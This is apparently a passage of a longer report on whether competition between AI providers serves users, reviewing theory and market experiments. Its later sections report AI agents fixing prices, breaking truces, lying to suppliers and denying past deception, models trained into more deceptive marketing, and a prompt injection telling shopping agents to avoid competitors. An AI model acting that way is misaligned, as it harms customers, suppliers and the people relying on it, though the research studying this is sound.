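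If company A had the only assistant, it would make the assistant useless, because an uninformed doctor gives everyone drug A. If company B had the only one, the assistant would recommend B for all 40 patients who need it and for almost 40 of the 60 who don't. The doctor would still follow a recommendation of B, since it would be right slightly more than half the time.

Under competition, neither plan is an equilibrium. If the doctor is learning nothing, company B can raise its value from 0.6 to 1.8 by telling the truth. If B is slanting its advice, company A can raise its value from 1.0 to 2.2 by telling the truth. Once both assistants are truthful, neither company can mislead the doctor alone, so truth-telling by both is an equilibrium. The doctor gets everything a perfectly honest assistant could offer, although each company would prefer to mislead.

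Competition passes the attribution test here if the alternative is only one of the drug companies. But the advice would also be honest if the two merged, because the merged company would earn its extra 2 whichever drug the doctor chose.

### Why the argument works more generally

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a general version. A user chooses an action without knowing the state of the world, such as which drug a patient needs. Let u be the user's utility, a number for how well things turn out, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the utilities of k providers. All of them depend on the user's action and the state. The theorem needs weights w₁ to wₖ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

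−ε ≤ w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities matches the user's to within ε, apart from a constant c. The *convex hull* is the set of all these weighted averages. In the doctor's case, weights of one half and c = −1 give a perfect match, because exactly one company earns the extra 2 on each prescription, which makes the companies' average equal to the doctor's value plus 1.

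Each provider commits to a way of conversing, as a company does when it releases a trained model, and the user picks the provider whose model is most useful. Let V* be the utility the user would get from a perfectly aligned model, one whose provider had the same utility function as the user. In every equilibrium, the user gets at least V* − 2ε.

To see why, suppose that in equilibrium the user gets an amount V below V*. Any provider could win the user by switching to the aligned model, but in equilibrium no provider gains by switching. The aligned model must therefore give each provider no more utility than it has now, so the weighted average of their utilities can't be higher either. That average is always within ε of the user's utility, so it is at least V* − ε under the aligned model and at most V + ε now. V* − ε is therefore at most V + ε, which means V is at least V* − 2ε. If utilities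 run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1.

If the user consults every provider before acting, as the doctor did, the same bound holds as long as an aligned model could reveal the best action, because it doesn't matter which provider reveals it. Collina and colleagues also cover users who learn only roughly how good each action is and sometimes choose a slightly worse one, though the possible loss is then larger.

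The benefit comes from companies reacting to each other, so having several advisers isn't enough by itself. If each drug company designed its assistant as though the other didn't exist, A's would be useless and B's would be slanted, and a doctor who consulted both would still cure only 60% of patients. Collina and colleagues give a similar example with a prosecutor and a defense attorney, in which the judge does no better than with no information.

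### Do real biases cancel out?

Opposing commercial interests are one way to meet the convex-hull condition. Another is for developers to aim at the user's utility and miss in different directions, so that their errors average out. Collina and colleagues prove that this works with high probability if the number of independently trained models exceeds

ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 254 models, and the user could still lose 0.2. It's a cautious bound, so fewer might do. But only a handful of companies build leading models, and they train them on much of the same text, so many of their mistakes are probably the same.

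Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of model outputs can come close to human answers. They had a language model rate films under 100 variants of a prompt and compared the ratings with the average human rating. The best weighted average had a squared error about 71% lower than that of the best single variant, but a simple average did worse than that variant. In American opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers came closer to individual people's answers than any one model's answers did.

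These tests support the claim that a mixture can match people better than its parts. They don't show that ε is small, because a mixture that beats the best single model may still have a large error, and the theorem depends on the largest error, not the average one. The models also weren't competing for users. Collina and colleagues did simulate competition, but with only five or six providers and a few possible actions. In most of those cases, moving from one provider to two helped the user considerably.

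The condition fails when all the providers share a bias. Suppose both drug companies sold the same drug and the doctor's alternative was to prescribe rest. Both would gain from every prescription, so every weighted average of their utilities would favor the drug. If their profit from the drug were large enough, neither would tell the doctor which patients could recover without it. Free social media feeds have this problem because they all earn money from each extra minute of a user's attention. Adding more feeds with the same business model wouldn't bring the average any closer to the interests of a user who would be better off closing the app.

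### When providers can't treat users differently

Real providers serve many people with different interests. In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can serve all of these people. They assume that a provider's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility roughly matches a weighted combination of the parts that concern that user.

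If providers can give each user a different model, in every equilibrium every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knows whatever the competing providers all know. The proof is almost the same as before, because a provider that could gain by serving one user better can do so without changing what anyone else sees. This argument no longer works if everyone must get the same model.

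In a simplified version of their example, two users, Carla and Dev, face a question with 20 equally likely answers. Each gets 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for declining, and 0 for a wrong answer. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without help both decline. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 earns 1 if Carla is right and 2 if Dev declines. Provider 2 earns 1 if Dev is right and 2 if Carla declines.

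| | Each user gets | Each provider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for everyone, both providers silent | 0.1 | 2 |
| Same model for everyone, answer revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Separate models, in equilibrium | 1 | 1 |

When each provider offers a single model to everyone and both stay silent, a provider that reveals the answer would see its earnings fall from 2 to 1, so silence by both is an equilibrium. Truth-telling by both is also an equilibrium, because neither could then hide the answer alone, so the bad outcome is possible but not certain. With separate models for each user, provider 1 can tell Carla and leave Dev uninformed, which would raise its earnings from 2 to 3. Provider 2 can do the same for Dev. Both users then learn the answer, and the providers end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. This happens only because the providers compete. A merged company would earn 4 from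 silence and 2 from revealing the answer, so it would tell nobody even if it could personalize.

Personalization helps in this model because users compare the providers and choose the best one. Few Uber and Lyft customers compare the two services, so customers have less protection when those companies personalize fares.

Collina and colleagues also show when a single model for everyone is safe. Each provider must benefit when its users do, with a utility that is within ε of a weighted sum of theirs, and one model must be best for all users, such as one that reveals everything its provider knows. A user then loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any provider puts on that user. When they fitted this condition to polling data, with language models as the providers and American political groups as the users, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model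 and over 10,000 with the worst. Even 7 gives a weak guarantee, since an ε of 0.05 then allows a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the typical 1/λ.

### Users who stay because the others stay

Recommendation systems learn from their users, unlike the drug companies' assistants, which are equally good however many doctors use them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that each choose a *bandit algorithm*, a program that tries out options and learns from the results which to recommend. Each platform wants as many users as possible. After both platforms have chosen, each of N users picks a platform and stays there.

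Let R(n) be what an algorithm gives each user when n people use it. With only one user, competition gives that user the highest R(1) that any algorithm offers. With N users, where N is large, and deployers that keep separate data, users can get any amount from the highest R(1) to the highest R(N) in equilibrium.

Suppose the best algorithm is worth 60 to a lone user and 90 to each of 1,000 people who use it together. An established platform has all 1,000 users, but its algorithm is poor and worth only 65 to each of them. A rival offers the best algorithm. The first person to switch would get only 60, so nobody does, although everyone would get 90 if they all moved together. The established platform keeps its users as long as it gives them at least 60. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that arriving slightly earlier than a rival can be enough to produce the worst of these outcomes. Competition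 still sets a minimum, because a platform with no rival could go below 60.

Regulators could make the platforms share their data, and the newcomer's algorithm would then be as well informed as the established one. But users of each platform would also benefit from tests done on the other. Suppose there are ten users, and a user who tests a new product loses 2 but produces a finding worth 1 to each of the ten. If everyone tests one product, each gains 10 − 2 = 8. A user whose platform assigns no tests would gain 9 from the other nine tests. Users therefore prefer the platform that assigns them fewer tests, and in this example all testing stops.

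In their own model, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users who share data can end up below the best achievable level for this reason, though never below what a lone user would get. In the one case where they compare the two arrangements, sharing data is better than the worst equilibrium with separate data but worse than the best one. Sharing data is therefore a reasonable policy if we expect an established platform to keep its users despite poor service, and a worse one if regulators can steer the market to the best equilibrium with separate data.

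### Too impatient to learn

Competition can also discourage platforms from testing unproven options when they keep their data to themselves. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that each learn only from their own users, who arrive one at a time and choose between them. A firm that tries an unproven option will usually serve the current user a little worse. If every user chooses whichever firm looks better at the time, the firm that experiments loses users and the data they would have provided. It then improves more slowly and loses more users, which the researchers call a "death spiral".

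In one theoretical model, whatever its rival does, each firm does best with a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best. Greedy algorithms often settle on a mediocre option and never discover a better one, so they serve current users well by current standards but leave later users worse off.

This changes if a small share of users choose a firm at random. Both firms then keep receiving some data, and a sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins all the other users. In simulations, giving one firm a head start also helped. That firm had reason to choose an algorithm that explored more, and users did better than when both firms started together. But the head start made it harder for the second firm to compete.

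Aridor and colleagues conclude that moderate competition works best. If users ignored quality altogether, a firm would have no reason to adopt a better algorithm. Fierce competition doesn't always favor the greedy algorithm, which sometimes lost in the simulations.

### More accurate predictions, fewer people served

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* that users may not benefit even when every company gets better data. Here is their main example, retold with music services.

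Three services compete for 100 listeners, of whom 60 want jazz and 40 want rock. The services know nothing else about them, so each recommends one genre to everybody. Listeners choose a service that recommends the genre they want, or pick one at random if none does. If all three recommended jazz, each would get a third of the listeners, about 33. A service that switched to rock would get all 40 rock listeners. In equilibrium, two services therefore recommend jazz and one recommends rock, so every listener can get the genre they want.

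Now all three services learn each listener's age.

| Group | Want jazz | Want rock | What the services offer | Listeners with no suitable service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 younger listeners | 20 | 30 | Two rock, one jazz | 0 |
| 50 older listeners | 40 | 10 | All jazz | 10 |

Each service gets about 17 of the older listeners by offering them jazz and would get only 10 by switching to rock, so none switches and the ten older rock fans are badly served. With the new data, a single service's errors would have fallen from 40 listeners to 30, but under competition the number of badly served listeners rises from 0 to 10. Competition still serves people better than a single service in both situations, but its advantage is smaller with the better data.

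In general, with two genres and m equal services, some service will cater to a minority that makes up more than 1/m of a group the services can't divide further. If the minority is smaller than that, every service caters to the majority. The fraction of users left badly served is the average, over all users, of the minority's share of their group, counting that share as zero wherever it is above 1/m. With six services the threshold falls to about 17%, so the older rock fans, who are 20% of their group, are served again.

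Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran simulations in which providers competed to classify 50,000 images, each representing a user. With five or eight providers, users did better when all the providers used features from AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, than when they all used features from the more accurate ResNet50. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50 features. It is hard to predict from accuracy alone which model will serve users better in a competitive market.

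In this model, two equal services both always cater to the majority, so users do no better than under monopoly. This result depends on badly served users still picking a service, as they do in the music example, so that a company loses nothing by ignoring them. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, assume instead that these users pick no service, and competition then works much better.

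In their model, a firm facing one rival has a market share of

(a + d)/2,

where a is the share of users for whom its predictions are right and d is the share for whom only its predictions are right. A firm can therefore gain by being less accurate overall if it is right about people whom its rival gets wrong. Suppose one classifier is right for 70 users out of 100 and another for 60, with 40 in both groups. If both firms use the first, they get 35 users each. If one switches to the second, it gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40, and its rival gets (70 + 30)/2 = 50. Both firms gain, and the number of users with at least one accurate option rises from 70 to 90.

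In experiments on synthetic and real data, Einav and Rosenfeld found that user welfare typically reached its maximum with only a few firms, after each had updated its model once. This is the most optimistic of the results on accuracy. It depends on firms being able to see how their rivals' models perform, and they suggest encouraging or requiring firms to make their models public. That could backfire if the firms also compete on price, because pricing programs can use the same kind of openness to punish price cuts.

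Both accuracy models count users as well served if at least one company gets them right. This makes sense for music, where listeners soon find out which app suits them. A patient who gets three different diagnoses from three AI systems is not well served just because one of them is correct. The theorem about biased providers also asks a lot of users, who must know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from its answers. (The next section covers experiments on deception by competing agents.)

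### What happens to outsiders?

None of the six papers gives any weight to third parties. In the two papers on accuracy and the two on bandit algorithms, companies want users, users want good service, and nobody else is affected. In the two papers by Collina and colleagues, each user's utility depends only on that user's own action and the state of the world. The follow-up mentions votes among the actions a provider might want to influence, although a vote affects many people besides the voter. It also considers how a new user can affect existing users, but not third parties. If the new user doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, existing users keep their guarantee when providers can personalize and may lose it otherwise.

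Omitting harm to outsiders can reverse the conclusion. In the model of two delivery apps with fixed prices, faster delivery benefited customers by 2 and harmed outsiders by 3, but a measure of user benefit would count it as a gain of 2.

The same can happen with the doctor. Suppose drug A is an antibiotic, and each prescription harms other people by 1.5 because it helps bacteria become resistant. The doctor and the companies ignore this, so they behave as before. The table gives totals for 100 patients.

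| Who offers an assistant | Patients cured | Prescriptions of A | Harm to others | Cures minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A only | 60 | 100 | 150 | −90 |
| Company B only | 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

Competition is still best for the doctor and the patients. For everyone together, it is much better than company A alone but worse than company B alone, whose slanted advice happens to keep people off the antibiotic. The convex-hull condition doesn't include the harm to others, so we can't tell from it whether competition will be better or worse for everyone than a single company.

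A doctor who fully counted the harm to outsiders would give everyone drug B, which would cure 40 patients and harm nobody else. The convex-hull condition would still hold, with a weight of 1/8 on company A and 7/8 on company B, so competition would serve this doctor as well as the first one. But few people ordering dinner think about the pedestrians on the courier's route, so an app perfectly aligned with those customers could still set dangerous deadlines.

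## Experiments with AI agents competing in markets

The doctor in the previous section gets honest advice from competing companies only because the doctor knows how each company's assistant behaves. Researchers have begun to run markets in which AI agents buy, sell or do both. In these markets, buyers can be fooled and sellers can write to each other. Some of the agents misled customers, fixed prices or accepted the first offer they received. Most of the experiments were not also run without rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior competition caused.

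### Training a model to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts in the article.

The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with short biographies. Some were fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

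For each product, the model being trained wrote two pitches and its reasoning for each, and the characters voted. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning pitch and its reasoning, and discarded the losing pitch. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what each character thought of the two pitches. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

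The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of 50%. Every character had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't grow and the whole gain was sales taken from the competitor.

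### How much deception was there?

The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates. In each cell below, the first number is the trained model's gain over an even split, in percentage points. The other two are the shares of messages that a checking model, GPT-4o, flagged before and after training.

| Model and method | Sales: deceptive pitches | Elections: disinformation | Social media: disinformation |
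|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1; 0.9% → 1.4% | +2.4; 5.7% → 7.0% | +5.4; 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5; 0.9% → 1.3% | +3.0; 5.7% → 7.2% | +7.5; 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3; 2.3% → 2.4% | +4.2; 5.1% → 6.4% | +2.8; 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9; 2.3% → 2.6% | +4.9; 5.1% → 6.4% | +2.4; 7.8% → 5.5% |

Two of the three headline pairs combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches comes from Llama with text feedback. In the elections, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama and the 22.3% increase from Qwen.

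The 14.0% figure is also fragile because the entire increase comes from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training.

Qwen's social media result is much more reliable. Text feedback raised the number of flagged posts from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and all three checks gave nearly the same figures. But the same method reduced flagged posts by 29% in Llama, which also became more popular, so a model can evidently get more likes without inventing more numbers.

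GPT-4o counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source. For example, one trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from the source's 78 to 80. This rule would also flag a correct figure from the model's training data, and would miss a false claim that contained no number.

El and Zou compared the checker's decisions with human judgments on 20 examples for each kind of misconduct. The two agreed on 18 examples for every kind except encouragement of unsafe behavior, where they agreed on 16. This agreement is reassuring about the common kinds of misconduct but not about deceptive pitches. A checker that wrongly flagged 2% of honest pitches would probably get all ten honest examples right, yet its false flags could still make up most of the flags in the sales column.

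El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches and populist language increased again, by an average of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The most consistent finding was the increase in populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which was clear for both models, both methods and both audiences. El and Zou count such language as a harm, though it isn't necessarily false.

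The use of simulated customers is a weakness of these experiments, but the simulation closely predicted human preferences in one test. When 38 people compared pitches for 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as in the simulation. However, these people weren't spending money and never received the products. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when its source didn't specify a material. A real buyer who found that this was false could return the case and leave a bad review, which would make such claims less profitable.

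### Would a company without rivals train the same model?

El and Zou's experiment can't separate the effects of competition, which they blame for these results, from the effects of training for approval in general. Both pitches in each training contest came from the same model, and in the final test that model competed against its own earlier version. An online shop with no competitors could train a model the same way by having it write two pitches for each product and learn from the one that sells more.

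A better test would be to train one model on contests with a rival's pitch and another on whether each customer buys at all, with the same amount of training. If both became equally deceptive, rivalry wouldn't be the cause. El and Zou didn't run this comparison, so their results are evidence about optimization pressure. Competition could still do harm by leading companies to train their models harder, but the experiment doesn't measure how much training companies choose to do.

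A company that supplies models can limit what its customers train them for. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. This limit applies to every campaign that uses the service, so none of them loses votes to another by following it. But a campaign can also train an open model like Qwen or Llama on its own computers, where OpenAI's rule has no effect.

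### Vending machines at the same location

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the startup Andon Labs, tests whether AI agents can run a business for a long time without help. An agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

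In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. For the July 2026 round, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the goal as making more money than the other models. Unlike an ordinary company's goal, this one makes a rival's loss as useful as the agent's own gain, so the agent has a reason to sabotage a rival even if it earns nothing from doing so.

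In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors (Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 wrote. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later, Futurism reports. When GPT-5.2's machine ran short of KitKats, Opus 4.6 raised its KitKat price by 75%, according to Radio Royal.

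In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the setting as a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents used human names in their emails. Each knew the others were AI models but not which model used which name.

All three agents were paying $1.50 for a drink when Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol, because it regarded the move as competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the management and asked it to penalize or disqualify Opus 5.

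### Why the agreements broke so easily

A one-cent price cut was enough because the drinks were the same and the machines stood side by side. Suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine, and machines with equal prices split the customers equally. At $2.15, each of the three machines earns 65 cents per sale but sells to only a third of the customers, so it averages about 22 cents per customer. If only one machine cuts its price to $2.14, it earns 64 cents from every customer, nearly three times as much.

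If the other two match the new price the next day, each machine earns about 21.3 cents per customer instead of 21.7. At that rate, it would take 127 days for the agent that cheated to lose what it gained on the first day. Matching a rival's price is therefore a very weak punishment. The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations kept prices high by answering a price cut with a much deeper one.

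According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. Customers pay less as soon as an agent breaks a truce. As with the pricing programs, competition does not explain the high prices, but it does explain the false promises, because an agent without rivals would have no one to make a truce with.

### The same models alone and with rivals

The table below compares how much each model earned in the solo and competitive versions. The first two rows come from the July round, and the other three come from a round that Andon Labs ran in September and described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

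| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model earned less with rivals nearby, as expected when machines share customers. Small differences in the table mean little because in September Andon Labs ran each model only six times alone and four times in the Arena. The solo averages also vary considerably, by about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

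Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers even when it had no rivals. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. These suppliers are third parties, and their losses mostly fail the attribution test because an agent with no rivals caused them too.

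Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the figure up. This rule is sensible because models also misremember prices. The examples show that agents lied both alone and in the Arena, but not whether rivals make them lie more. Counting such lies per email in each setting would show whether they do.

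Price fixing requires more than one agent, and it varied so much between models that competition alone can't explain it. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and deceived no one, but also earned less. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

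Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. These three models competed for the same kind of customers as the July models, with much the same tools, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

Honesty didn't always reduce profits either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-5.5 also beat the less honest Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. A deployer doesn't necessarily need a dishonest agent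 to make a profit.

### No police, and perhaps no real victims

Agents in the July round could report misconduct to a management address. They always received a reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever intervened. In a real market, price fixing can bring large fines and prison sentences, and the agents' emails would have given prosecutors a complete record of it.

The agents knew that the agreements could be illegal. Opus 5 noted that price fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead. This suggests that knowing the law isn't enough to stop some agents when there's no enforcement. We don't know what they would do if a cartel could cost them half their balance, a penalty that would be easy to add to the simulation.

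An agent may also behave differently because it suspects that the market isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 wondered throughout a year-long solo run whether it was taking a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and ranked twelfth.

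Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. An agent that thinks its customers are imaginary may see no harm in refusing them refunds, as a person might lie in a game of poker but not at work. An agent that expects someone to read its emails may be more honest than it would be in a real business. Opus 5.5 might have refused to collude because it had better values or because it was better at guessing what its examiners wanted.

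In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' latest benchmark, AI agents invent businesses for real customers and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least, losing an average of $89 per business.

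These agents mostly weren't competing for the same customers (one business was called Same Day Funeral Programs and another Santa Picked Up), so the test reveals little about rivalry. It does show that selling is easier on the simulated street, where OpenAI's models earned thousands of dollars, while a newer one made no real sales in three days. The test's rules also prohibited two of the easier ways to mistreat people by requiring easy refunds and banning unsolicited messages to potential customers.

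### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Competition between sellers helps customers only if the customers or their shopping agents compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

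A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A complete match is worth $22, so the customer gains $12 if the agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $10 if it pays the same amount at one without music.

When each agent received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, though the leading models still did better than an agent that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for live music.

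Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than this result suggests. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The most important bias was towards whichever business made the first offer. Agents chose the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased in one market, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of the search results affected the leading models much less.

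A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But a restaurant that answers in one second could win the order from a better and cheaper one that takes five, so businesses that noticed this would have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. A restaurant with no rivals would have no reason to reply first, so this change in the objective would pass the attribution test. The businesses in the experiment didn't learn from their sales, so Bansal and colleagues couldn't observe whether they would start competing on speed.

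This bias also undermines the theorem about competing providers, which assumes that users choose the one most useful to them. If an agent stops at the first acceptable offer, a business that improves its own offer may gain nothing. The marketplace may be able to fix this fairly easily, for instance by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

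### Fake awards and false alarms

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses in the simulation try to manipulate the shopping agents. Some of the businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, in which text meant to be read as information contains instructions to the AI. One was written as an emergency message from the system and told agents not to contact the competitors.

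Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of the manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often gave every order to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. How well customers were protected from dishonest sellers therefore depended heavily on which model shopped for them.

The experiment shows how much a dishonest business could gain if shoppers used a vulnerable model. It doesn't show that competition leads businesses to manipulate, because the researchers wrote the manipulative descriptions themselves. But with El and Zou's training method, a seller could cheat without deciding to. It could generate thousands of pitches, test them on the same model that its customers use and keep the ones that sell. Some of those might work for the same reasons as the fake awards.

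A monopolist could also use a false claim to sell something people don't need, but with no rivals, it would have no reason to invent a food poisoning outbreak at another restaurant. The result of the attribution test therefore depends on whether a trick attracts new customers or takes them from a competitor.

### Stronger agents at Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real goods for real people. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and bargained on the company's chat system without asking them for approval. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

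Anthropic secretly ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because the assignment was random, differences in results can be attributed to the model much more confidently than if people had bought different agents.

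Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus earned a seller $2.68 more on average and saved a buyer $2.45, when the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The effect on whether any particular item sold was smaller and not statistically significant.

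Any price advantage one person gains is a loss to the other person in the trade. With about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, as in the real run, someone with Opus would gain roughly $14 over someone with Haiku. This gives each person a reason to pay for a stronger agent, but much of what they pay for is an advantage that would disappear if everyone upgraded.

The Opus agents' extra deals may have come from reaching willing buyers before Haiku agents did, rather than from an increase in total trade. The real run, which used only Opus agents, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs, only one of which used Opus throughout, averaged 199. Four runs are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that more Opus agents meant more trade.

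Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Some may have cared more about getting the right snowboard than about saving $2.45, but employees had no easy way to know what a better agent would have paid.

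In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions it received. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher initial asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the agent did so.

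Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending the company's money and would meet to hand over the goods. Some asked their agents to be nice for that reason. A company selling to strangers would have more to gain from bargaining hard and less to lose from making a bad impression, so the gap between strong and weak agents could be larger there. Customers could also protect themselves better by sending two agents to bargain for the same item and comparing the results.

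## AI assistants and agents now competing for customers

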